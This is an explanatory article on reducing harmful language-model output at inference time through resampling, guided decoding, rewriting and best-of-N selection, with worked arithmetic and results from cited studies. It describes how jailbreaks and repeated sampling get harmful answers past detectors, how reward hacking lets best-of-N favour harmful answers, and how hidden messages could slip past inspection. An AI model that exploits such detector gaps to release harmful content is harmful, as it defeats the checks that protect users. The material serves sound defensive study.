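# Reducing harmful language model output at inference time by resampling, guided decoding and rewriting

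## What can be done about a harmful answer after a model has been trained?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer piece by piece, and sometimes the answer is harmful. It might insult a group of people, give working instructions for a crime, or encourage someone considering self-harm to go through with it. Developers train their models to avoid this. The training makes harmful answers much rarer, but some remain. They have to be dealt with at inference time, the stage when a finished model is used to produce output.

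Three methods can reduce harmful output after training without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Resampling generates new answers until one passes a safety check. Guided decoding uses a safety score to influence the text as the model generates it. Rewriting edits the finished answer. Each method depends on an automatic tool for telling harmful text from harmless text. All such tools make mistakes, which limits how safe any of the three methods can make a system.

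### Why one prompt can get both a safe and a harmful answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

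*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the random choice of the next token to throwing a dart at a strip divided into one piece per token, with each piece's length proportional to the token's probability. A token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the strip, so the dart misses it more than half the time. If the most likely token has probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, it is chosen all ten times in about one of every 3,000 attempts. Two long answers to the same prompt therefore almost never match word for word, and an early difference affects the rest of the answer because every later probability depends on the text so far.

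Two common settings change the token probabilities before the model samples from them. A low temperature makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, while a high temperature evens out the probabilities. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 90 or 95%. Neither setting distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. Insults usually consist of common words, so a model can still produce them after the least probable tokens are removed.

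Safety training lowers the scores of tokens that lead towards harmful answers, but it can't make their probabilities zero, because the exponential of any finite score is above zero. In small open-weight models, the remaining probabilities are not negligible. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks in the wording. When the program always took the most probable token, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random draws per request, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

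A model's answers to the same harmful request can vary within as few as 20 draws. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests through four open-weight models 20 times each, changing the temperature and the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices). Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests got answers in more than one of three categories (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance). Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, so much of the variation occurs where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5–12% of requests got answers in more than one category. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and to noise in the model that labelled the answers.

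Large commercial models do better on a single try. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a safety report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76% on requests that violate its policies, against 97.27% for Opus 4. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 99.78%, according to the review *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. But in 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Angell and colleagues point out that even if each query has only a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a service that handles a million queries a day will produce one such answer a day on average.

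### The detector and its two errors

A detector is any model or rule that scores a text for harm. It may be a list of forbidden words, a small classifier, or a second language model trained to grade answers. Most return a number, and whoever runs the system chooses the threshold below which a text passes.

Suppose a user makes a harmless request for a short, funny toast for a colleague's retirement. In every 1,000 toasts, the base model, meaning the language model whose output the system is supposed to make safer, would write 50 with a demeaning joke about old people. Suppose the detector catches 45 of those 50 and also blocks 19 of the 950 decent toasts. The 5 bad toasts that get through are false acceptances, and the 19 decent ones that are blocked are false rejections. In total, 936 toasts pass, so the acceptance rate for this prompt is 93.6%. A stricter threshold would probably stop some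 of the 5 but would also block more decent toasts, so reducing both errors at once requires a better detector.

The chance of wrongly flagging at least one harmless answer rises with the number of answers a system checks. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, a detector decided which answers counted as harmful. If it had wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would have marked about 63% of requests as failures after 10,000 draws each, even if every answer was harmless. Olmo-3-7B's failure rate of 17.9% suggests that the detector errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of Llama's 74.0% may be detector error.

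Besides detectors, a system can use a reward model to rank several candidate answers. A reward model is trained to score how good an answer is, usually for helpfulness as well as safety. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero only when the two are identical. It is useful here because an intervention that makes answers safer also shifts them away from what the base model would have written, and some of that shift is unwanted.

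### What each method would do with the toast

Say the base model has produced a toast in which the retiring colleague is "too senile to find the office".

With resampling, the system discards a finished toast if the detector scores it above the threshold, and the base model writes another from the beginning. Releasing the first toast that passes is called rejection sampling. A variant, best-of-N, draws a fixed number of toasts, say eight, and releases the one a reward model scores highest. The user sees only the released toast, which the base model wrote unaided.

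Guided decoding acts earlier, while the model is still writing. When the toast has reached the word "too", the base model may give "senile" a probability of 0.10. If that continuation gets a bad safety score, the program cuts its probability to around 0.01, scales up the other candidates so that the total is one again, and then samples the next word. Some versions choose between several candidate sentences instead of adjusting single tokens. Both approaches steer the toast away from the harmful version before it is written in full.

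A rewriter edits the toast after it is complete. Ideally, it keeps the anecdotes and the length and changes the offending line to "too busy in the garden to find the office". The rewriter is usually also a language model, so it may miss the problem or spoil the joke.

Plain blocking is simpler than any of these methods. The system replaces any answer that fails the check with a refusal. In the example above, that would turn away 64 of every 1,000 users, all of whom made harmless requests, even though the model writes a decent toast 95% of the time. The main reason to use the more elaborate methods is to help users like these. When the request itself is harmful, a refusal may be the right answer, and there is much less to gain from the other methods.

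Other safeguards change the model or its input. Retraining alters the weights, which changes the answers to every later prompt, but it is slow and expensive if a policy changes often. Adding safety instructions to the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the probabilities before the model generates its first token. Anthropic reports that such instructions improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests. Activation editing changes the model's internal values while it is computing. A program averages these values over prompts that show some concept, subtracts the average over contrasting prompts, and adds a multiple of the difference. The technique can make a model safer or less safe. Angell and colleagues used it to make deliberately unsafe versions of their models, so they needed far fewer samples to estimate the frequency of rare harmful answers.

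Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, draw on more than 230 papers to survey ways of controlling a trained model's output. They sort the methods into three groups: controls around the model, manipulations inside it, and arrangements of several cooperating models. Resampling and guided decoding are both in the first group. Guided decoding is a family of its own there, while resampling appears as regeneration, which a guardrail can use when a check fails, instead of blocking or redacting the answer. Rewriting appears in two groups. Redaction, a crude form of it, is in the first, and a more elaborate form is in the third, where one model gives another feedback on a draft.

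Resampling and rewriting need only the model's text, so they can be used on a model that a customer reaches only through a provider's interface. Guided decoding has to change the token probabilities, which many providers don't allow, so the survey is wrong to describe all the outer controls as usable on such models. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) notes that some runtime defences need access to the scores or to the decoding process. Bai and colleagues write that none of the outer controls can give a formal guarantee alone, that strict settings make the model less helpful, and that attackers who adapt can get around fixed detectors. They recommend combining methods but acknowledge that nobody understands very well how the combinations behave.

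### How researchers measure the result

Two measures from research on toxic language use 25 continuations of each prompt, which a detector scores for toxicity from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Both figures would rise with more continuations per prompt, so they are comparable only between experiments that use the same number.

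Work on deliberate misuse relies on the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that end in a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that some papers score one try per prompt, while others count a prompt as successful if any of several hundred tries works. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. They also drew 50 answers to each of 160 unmodified prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat at a very high temperature, and 83% of the prompts produced a harmful answer at least once. An earlier evaluation had reported 31% for the same prompts and model with one try, so attackers can evidently use resampling too.

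The detector that grades the answers, usually called a judge, also distorts the rate. On average, the measured rate equals the true rate times the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, plus the share of answers that are harmless times the fraction of those that it wrongly flags. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge's mix of missed harmful answers and wrongly flagged harmless ones differs between the two systems.

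A system can reach a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so careful studies also report how often it refuses harmless requests. This refusal rate can rise as the attack success rate falls. Claude Opus 4.5 had a harmless response rate of 99.78%, but it refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Much of the work on toxic language goes back to *RealToxicityPrompts*, a dataset by Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020). They took 100,000 English sentences from web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt for a model to continue. They picked 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, because a random selection would have contained very few toxic ones. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic.

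The scores came from Perspective API, a free detector run by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. It defines a toxic comment roughly as one that is rude or unreasonable and may make people leave a discussion. Polite instructions for making a weapon would not count as toxic, so results on this dataset are evidence about insults and abuse but hardly at all about dangerous information. Perspective also has known biases, for instance against text that mentions minority identities.

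| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

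GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that became the usual test subject, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, 48% would correspond to about 2.6% per continuation; the risk is uneven, so the true average must be somewhat higher. Gehman and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9 throughout, so cutting off improbable tokens had not solved the problem. The models in the table predate today's safety training, so it is a poor guide to how current models behave, but it is useful as a common baseline.

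*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained its Perspective API toxicity detector without version numbers, and that rescoring the same prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Toxicity figures from different years therefore cannot safely be compared. Nobody will be able to recompute them after the service closes on December 31, 2026, the date given in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

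For 1,225 prompts, all five models in the table produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 for toxicity. For 327 of those prompts, so did every other model in the study, including versions of GPT-2 that the researchers had retrained or steered to be less toxic. Many of the 327 were themselves toxic, but others were innocuous fragments that ended in an opening quotation mark or in words like "full of".

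## How does resampling remove harmful answers, and how many tries does it take?

Since the base model's answers to one prompt vary, a second attempt may be harmless where the first was harmful. Rejection sampling makes use of this with a simple loop:

1. The base model writes a complete answer to the user's prompt.
2. The detector scores the answer.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the program releases the answer and stops.
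4. If it doesn't, the program deletes the answer and returns to step 1 with the same prompt.
5. After K failed tries, the program gives up and uses a fallback.

The detector should read the prompt along with the answer. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* that a reply like "I agree with you" looks harmless until one sees that the user has just said something abusive.

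The loop also needs randomness, so most retries at temperature zero would be wasted. A higher temperature makes the retries more varied but can also make them more harmful. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) cites earlier work in which just changing settings such as the temperature substantially raised the rate of harmful answers, even in safety-trained models.

If the detector rejects every candidate, the system usually falls back on a refusal or a stock reply. It can instead release the candidate with the best safety score, so the user always gets an answer, but sometimes one that the detector has rejected. *SafeSpec* (2026) applies a similar idea to parts of an answer. When a step scores badly, the system draws K candidates for that step and keeps the safest, whereas a standard safety filter would stop with a fixed refusal. The reasoning is that an attack makes safe continuations rare without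 eliminating them, so further draws may find one.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Take a single prompt, and let h be the share of the base model's answers to it that are harmful. The detector wrongly accepts a share m of the harmful answers and wrongly rejects a share r of the harmless ones. An answer can pass either because it is harmful and the detector misses it, or because it is harmless and the detector gets it right. The acceptance rate is therefore

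a = h·m + (1 − h)(1 − r).

Each try is a fresh draw with the same chance a of passing. The loop ends on the first try with probability a, on the second with probability (1 − a)a, and so on. Without a cap, it takes 1/a tries on average. With a cap of K tries, all of them fail with probability (1 − a)ᴷ, and the average number of tries is (1 − (1 − a)ᴷ)/a, as Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) show for their own version of the loop in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*.

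The harmful share of accepted answers is h·m/a, which does not depend on the cap K. An answer that passes on the tenth try is as likely to be harmful as one that passes on the first, because the same model wrote both and the same detector checked both. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, prove that the cap in a related method likewise changes how often the system gives up, but not the mix of answers it releases.

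Before the check, the odds that an answer is harmful are h to 1 − h. The check multiplies these odds by m/(1 − r) for accepted answers, where m is the share of harmful answers the detector wrongly accepts and r is the share of harmless answers it wrongly rejects. If both error rates are 5%, the factor is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Allowing more tries doesn't lower the odds that an accepted answer is harmful any further.

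### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose the first prompt asks for a joke about a politician, and 30% of the base model's answers are harmful. With the detector just described, the acceptance rate is 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.68. The program needs about 1.5 tries on average, and about 2.2% of the answers it releases are harmful, down from 30%.

The second prompt is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. It gets harmful answers 99% of the time, so the acceptance rate is 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.059. The program needs about 17 tries on average, and about 84% of the answers it releases are harmful.

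The table gives the outcome for every 100 users who send each prompt, if the fallback is a refusal. A cap of 1 is the same as plain blocking.

| Cap on tries | Joke: refusals | Joke: harmful answers | Jailbreak: refusals | Jailbreak: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1.5 | 94 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 78 | 18 |
| 16 | 0 | 2.2 | 38 | 52 |
| 64 | 0 | 2.2 | 2 | 82 |

For the joke, allowing four tries instead of one nearly eliminates refusals, and fewer than one extra user in 100 gets a harmful answer. For the jailbreak, extra tries mostly turn refusals into harmful answers. Resampling makes the system more helpful than blocking does, but never safer.

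Even the figure of 17 tries makes the method look better than it is. A perfect detector would need 100 tries on average for the jailbreak, because only one answer in 100 is harmless. The imperfect detector stops sooner because it usually accepts a harmful answer before a harmless one turns up. If it wrongly accepted only 0.5% of harmful answers, the harmful share among released answers would fall to 34%, but the average number of tries would rise to 69. Reducing the share to 2% would require a detector that wrongly accepts only about one in 5,000 harmful answers.

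The choice of fallback hardly matters for the joke, since only 1% of users reach it after four tries. For the jailbreak, about 96 of every 100 users get a harmful answer if the program falls back on the least bad of the four rejected answers, compared with 18 if it falls back on a refusal. Nearly everything the detector rejects on this prompt is harmful, so the four rejected answers almost never include a good one.

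Most everyday prompts are easier than either of these. For the retirement toast in the earlier example, resampling reduces the share of demeaning toasts from 5% to about 0.5% and takes 1.07 tries on average. With a cap of four tries, about one user in 60,000 gets a refusal, compared with 64 in 1,000 under plain blocking.

The method also suits very rare harm, like the occasional harmful answers that Angell and colleagues got from safety-trained models. If the probability of a harmful answer is one in 10,000, the detector in the example reduces it to about one in 190,000, and the program generates only about 5% more text.

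### Hard prompts take most of the tries

Results vary considerably from prompt to prompt, which averages don't show. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to predict how often repeated attacks will succeed.

The same unevenness affects a defender who retries. Suppose nine users in ten send the joke prompt and one in ten sends the jailbreak. Without a cap on retries, the average is 3.0 tries per user, rather than the 1.6 you would get by dividing 1 by the average acceptance rate of 0.62. The jailbreak takes up more than half of all tries and accounts for about four fifths of the harmful answers released.

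In this mixture, about 3% of all released answers are harmful with one try, and about 10% with unlimited tries. Without a cap, every jailbreak attempt eventually gets some answer past the detector, so the hard prompt contributes more of the released answers, even though the harmful share for each prompt stays the same.

Repeated rejections therefore suggest a problem with the prompt. In this example, four rejections raise the probability that the prompt is the jailbreak from 10% to 89%. This is a good reason to set a low cap on tries and send a refusal once the program reaches it. If the request is itself harmful, most harmless answers to it are probably refusals anyway, so the program would use many more tries to find a refusal it could have sent immediately.

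Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove a more general limit that doesn't require separate figures for the two kinds of error. If the detector scores answers from 0 (harmful) to 1 (safe) and accepts those that score at least b, the harmful share of accepted answers is at most E/(b²a). Here a is the acceptance rate and E is the detector's average squared error, both measured on the base model's answers to a given prompt. If the error stays the same, this limit rises as the acceptance rate falls. A detector that performs well on average can therefore offer almost no guarantee on a prompt where few answers pass.

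### Early systems

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind built a test-time filter that is a clear early example of resampling. The base model had 1.4 billion parameters. The detector was a separate classifier based on BERT, a small language model, which they trained on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They didn't use Perspective API as the filter because they were using it to grade the results.

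The program drew up to four continuations and released the first with a BERT toxicity score below 0.01. If none qualified, it released the one with the lowest score. The researchers capped the number at four to save computation. They tested the filter on RealToxicityPrompts, both alone and combined with training the base model on only the least toxic 22% of its documents.

| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts |
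|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Test-time filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Filtered training data | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The filter did better than retraining on much cleaner data, and the two together did better still. Toxicity probability covers 25 continuations per prompt, so the rates for single continuations are much lower. If all prompts of one type carried the same risk, the filter would have reduced the toxic share of continuations fivefold on toxic prompts, from about 7.8% to 1.5%, and elevenfold on non-toxic ones, from about 2.3% to 0.2%. The reduction was probably smaller on toxic prompts because they would use up all four tries more often, and the program would then release a continuation it had rejected. All these scores are automatic, and human raters often disagreed with the high scores that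 remained after filtering.

Google's dialogue model LaMDA both generated candidate replies and scored them (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). Crowdworkers labelled replies from 8,000 conversations for safety, and the researchers trained LaMDA to predict those labels. To score a candidate, the program added the name of an attribute, such as safety, after the reply and measured the probability the model gave to the desired rating. This took little extra computation because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply. The program dropped candidates below a safety threshold, then ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were, with sensibleness counting three times as much as either of the others.

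LaMDA became considerably safer, but it's hard to say how much of this came from filtering the candidates. The researchers also trained the model on 800,000 turns of dialogue, selected from 2.5 million using the same safety and quality scores, and they report the combined effect. Another possible weakness is that a model that judges its own replies may misjudge the kinds of harmful text it tends to write. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that a "long tail" of inappropriate replies remained.

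### Tests on more recent models

Wachi and colleagues provide the most direct recent measurement. They drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 714 test prompts, which came from three collections of harmful requests and attacks. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to detect harmful answers and a second classifier, from the HarmBench project, as the ground truth. With one answer drawn per prompt, 9.1% of the answers that Llama Guard accepted were harmful according to the HarmBench classifier, though some of those may be classifier errors.

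More draws did not help with every prompt. In 1.6% of the cases where at least one of the 256 answers passed Llama Guard, HarmBench classified every answer that passed as harmful.

The same researchers also ran a simulation in which 39% of answers were safe and accepted, 1% were harmful and accepted, and the detector correctly rejected the rest, so 2.5% of accepted answers should be harmful. When the program picked at random among the accepted answers, the measured share stayed close to 2.5% as the number of draws grew to 8,192, but picking the answer with the highest reward gave a very different result.

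*Saffron-1* (2025) included best-of-N sampling among the defences it tested on Llama 3 8B. The attack supplied the opening words of the model's answer, and without a defence it succeeded 89.7% of the time on one set of harmful requests. Every defence lowered that rate, and the paper's own method lowered it the most, to 40.9%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B are both small models from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to the large commercial models of 2026. But they show that a modern detector still lets through a noticeable share of harmful answers under adversarial prompts.

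### Replacing the harm detector with other models

Since extra tries can't correct the detector, some researchers have changed the rule for accepting an answer. For a chatbot that should discuss only one subject, such as health, Emde and colleagues train a small "guide" model only on text about that subject. The program accepts an answer if the ratio of the base model's probability for it to the guide's is below a limit, which is higher for longer answers. An off-topic answer that has a very low probability under the guide can therefore pass only if the base model was also very unlikely to write it.

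This guarantees that for every prompt, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, the probability of releasing a particular text y of N tokens is at most 2ᶜᴺ·K·G(y), where c is the allowance per token, K is the maximum number of tries, and G(y) is the guide's probability for the text. Allowing ten tries instead of one makes the bound ten times weaker. Emde and colleagues report that extra tries were still worthwhile, because many more on-topic answers passed and the bounds were already small.

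With a single try, the system could limit the probability of each off-topic text in the test set to one in 100,000 while wrongly rejecting 15% of proper medical answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. The guarantee covers each text separately, so the total probability of producing any off-topic answer could be much higher. The guide also isn't given the prompt, so it might accept "once a year", a good answer to a question about tax returns, as advice on how often to shower.

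Kalai and colleagues propose consensus sampling, which compares several models to reduce harm that no inspection of the answer can reveal, such as a secret message encoded in ordinary text or a well-hidden security flaw in a long program. An ordinary detector would accept practically all such answers, so resampling with one would remove almost none of them. In each round of consensus sampling, the program picks one of k models at random, draws an answer from it, and computes the probability that each model gives to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k. If it has not accepted an answer after R rounds, it stops without returning one.

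Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If only one model could write the answer, the two lowest probabilities are zero and the program always rejects it. If all three are equally likely to write it, the program always accepts it. Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models, even if nobody knows which models those are. Here too, each extra round raises this limit.

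The method needs access to the models' probabilities. It often returns no answer if the models word their answers differently, as even harmless language models tend to do. It is also better suited to a flaw hidden in one model than to jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models, which may then agree on a harmful answer.

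## Why can picking the best of many answers make the result less safe?

Rejection sampling releases the first answer that passes the detector, even if the next one would have been much better. Best-of-N sampling instead generates N answers and releases the one a reward model scores highest. A constrained version first discards every answer the detector rejects and ranks only the rest, much as Google's LaMDA did. If no answer passes, it returns a refusal or nothing.

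Picking the top-ranked answer may be less safe than rejection sampling, even though the detector makes the same errors in both methods. Rejection sampling takes accepted answers as they come, but harmful answers that the detector wrongly accepts may be far more common among the top-ranked answers than among accepted answers in general.

### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

An answer's rank u is the share of the base model's answers that score lower. Best-of-N picks an answer only if the other N − 1 candidates all rank below it, which happens with probability uᴺ⁻¹. The answer has N chances to be among the candidates, so best-of-N multiplies the base model's probability for it by N·uᴺ⁻¹. With N = 16, the best answers become 16 times as likely, while an answer of median rank becomes about 2,000 times less likely. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*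 (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula that allows for the same answer turning up twice.

Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the released answers gives the KL divergence from the base model:

log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.55 for N = 256. It is exact if no two answers tie and an upper bound if some do. It is the same for every prompt, base model and reward model. In the constrained form, the detector adds log(1/a), where a is the acceptance rate. For the politician joke, a is 0.68, so the detector adds 0.39.

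KL divergence is an average and doesn't measure whether the output has moved towards harmful answers or away from them. The small increase in these figures, 2.7 for 16 times as many candidates, is therefore weak evidence of safety. The factor N matters more. If the base model writes a certain kind of answer once in 1,000 tries and the reward model ranks it above everything else, best-of-256 will return it 23% of the time.

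### How a longer search finds the reward model's mistakes

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that reward models learn from people's preferences between two answers to the same prompt. Training adjusts the answers' scores, r₁ and r₂, so that 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)) matches the probability that people prefer answer 1. These scores are estimates, and they are likely to be less accurate for unusual answers than for the ordinary ones that people mostly compared.

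The score can be treated as true quality plus an error. A single random answer's error is as likely to be negative as positive, but the highest of 256 scores probably belongs to an answer with a large positive error. As N grows, true quality may still improve, though more slowly than the score. However, if errors vary more than quality does, especially at the extremes, extra candidates mostly add bigger errors, and the quality of the selected answer starts to fall. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. It also occurs when developers train a language model against a reward model, so they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, as Liu and colleagues describe. In plain best-of-N, the only similar restraint is keeping N small.

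Mathematics problems show the effect clearly because a program can check the answers. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 answers from each of three base models to each of 1,319 school-level problems, then simulated best-of-N. As N increased, the average score of the selected answers kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on the same problems.

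### How ranking multiplies the detector's errors

Adding a detector doesn't solve this problem, because the detector also makes errors. Wachi and colleagues split the failure into contamination and amplification. Contamination is the harmful material that the detector wrongly accepts. Amplification is the increase in that material's share when the program picks the accepted answer with the highest reward. They call it safety hacking when the system releases a harmful answer that the detector accepted.

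The retirement toast example shows how large the increase can be. Under rejection sampling, about 0.5% of the released toasts were demeaning, because 5 in every 1,000 toasts were demeaning but got past the detector. Suppose the reward model scores crude humour so highly that those 5 outrank all the decent toasts. The program then releases a demeaning toast whenever its N candidates include at least one of them, which has a probability of 1 − 0.995ᴺ. That is 4% for N = 8, 39% for N = 100 and 95% for N = 600.

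Suppose the detector accepts some harmful answers, which make up a share ε of the base model's output, and these outrank all the safe ones. The probability of selecting a harmful answer is then about 63% with 1/ε candidates and about 95% with 3/ε. A detector that wrongly accepts a tenth as many harmful answers still reaches the same probabilities with ten times as many candidates.

High average accuracy in the detector and reward model offers little protection here. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, in which both models are exactly right about the safe answer and wrong about the harmful one. Each model's root-mean-square error is proportional to √ε, where ε is the probability of the harmful answer, so the error shrinks towards zero as that answer becomes rarer. Best-of-N sampling still finds the harmful answer nearly every time if N is large enough.

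Picking the highest-scoring answer from more candidates can make a harmful result more likely even when some safe answers outscore harmful ones. The effect depends on how often safe and harmful answers get reward scores above a high threshold t. Let A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, accepted and scored above t, and let B(t) be the same probability for a harmful draw. On average, N candidates include N·A(t) accepted safe answers above the threshold and N·B(t) accepted harmful ones. If t can rise with N so that N·A(t) goes to zero while N·B(t) grows without limit, the probability of releasing a harmful answer tends to one.

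For a fixed N, the probability of a harmful release is at least

(1 − A(t))ᴺ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ᴺ,

which is the chance that no safe candidate scores above t and at least one harmful candidate does.

A rare group of answers can dominate in this way if its scores vary more. When the reward model's overestimates are normally distributed, with a larger standard deviation for harmful answers than for safe ones, harmful answers eventually win as N grows, however few of them the detector lets through. If this happens on 5% of prompts, the harmful share over all prompts can't settle below 5% at large N. If safe answers have the longer upper tail instead, choosing the highest score makes harmful releases rarer.

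### What the experiments found

Wachi and colleagues first tested the argument in the simulation mentioned earlier, in which 2.5% of the accepted answers were harmful. Safe answers had a true quality of 0.8 and harmful ones 0.2. The simulated reward model added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the safe answers and 1.0 to the harmful ones.

The share of released answers that were harmful rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws, while average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Few systems would generate 8,192 answers to one prompt, but the same settings imply a harmful share of roughly 10% with 64 draws.

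The result depends heavily on how much the scores of harmful answers vary. When the researchers reduced the standard deviation for harmful answers from 1.0 to 0.6, the harmful share at 8,192 draws was 70%. When they set it to 0.2, the same as for safe answers, harmful selections disappeared by 32 draws. The simulation confirms that the mechanism works as described, but it does not show whether real reward models behave this way.

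To find out, the researchers reused the Qwen2.5-7B answers they had filtered with Llama Guard and labelled with the HarmBench classifier. They ranked the accepted answers with each of two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, and kept everything else the same.

| Share of released answers | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, N = 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Harmful, N = 256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Harmful at N = 256 because no safe answer passed | 1.6% | 1.6% |
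| Harmful at N = 256 because a harmful answer outranked the safe ones | 11.7% | 5.3% |

The last two rows add up to the second, apart from rounding. Cases where no safe answer passed became rarer as N grew, since a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one. With Beaver, the harmful share rose anyway because harmful answers ranked first more often. Harmful answers had the longer upper tail under Beaver and safe answers had it under Skywork, as the theory requires.

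Part of the reason is probably that Beaver was built to score helpfulness, not harm. It comes from Safe RLHF, a training method that uses a separate model to score harm. Detailed instructions for a crime are helpful in a narrow sense, so it isn't surprising that they score well. Wachi and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini grade the answers on a scale that gave no credit to harmful or useless ones. As N grew, the answers selected by Beaver got higher Beaver scores but worse grades.

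Replacing Llama Guard with ShieldGemma as the detector, while still ranking with Beaver, gave a similar but weaker result, with the harmful share rising from 12.1% to 14.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point, so this is not strong evidence by itself. The ranking may also favour answers that the HarmBench classifier wrongly labels as harmful, such as long and detailed ones. Still, the comparison between Beaver and Skywork used the same answers and the same labels, so the opposite trends must come from the rankings.

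### Limiting how much the ranking can favour an answer

Since the damage comes from concentrating on the very highest scores, one remedy is to choose less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues adapt a method from Huang and colleagues and apply it to the accepted answers only. The program first cuts off extreme reward scores at fixed limits. It then gives each accepted answer a weight of

max(0, (r − λ)/β),

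where r is the answer's score, β controls how cautious the choice is, and the program sets λ so that the weights average one. Finally, it picks an answer at random with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose three accepted answers have scores of 1, 2 and 3. If β is 1, λ is also 1, and the program picks the answers with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If β is 2, the probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large one gives a random choice.

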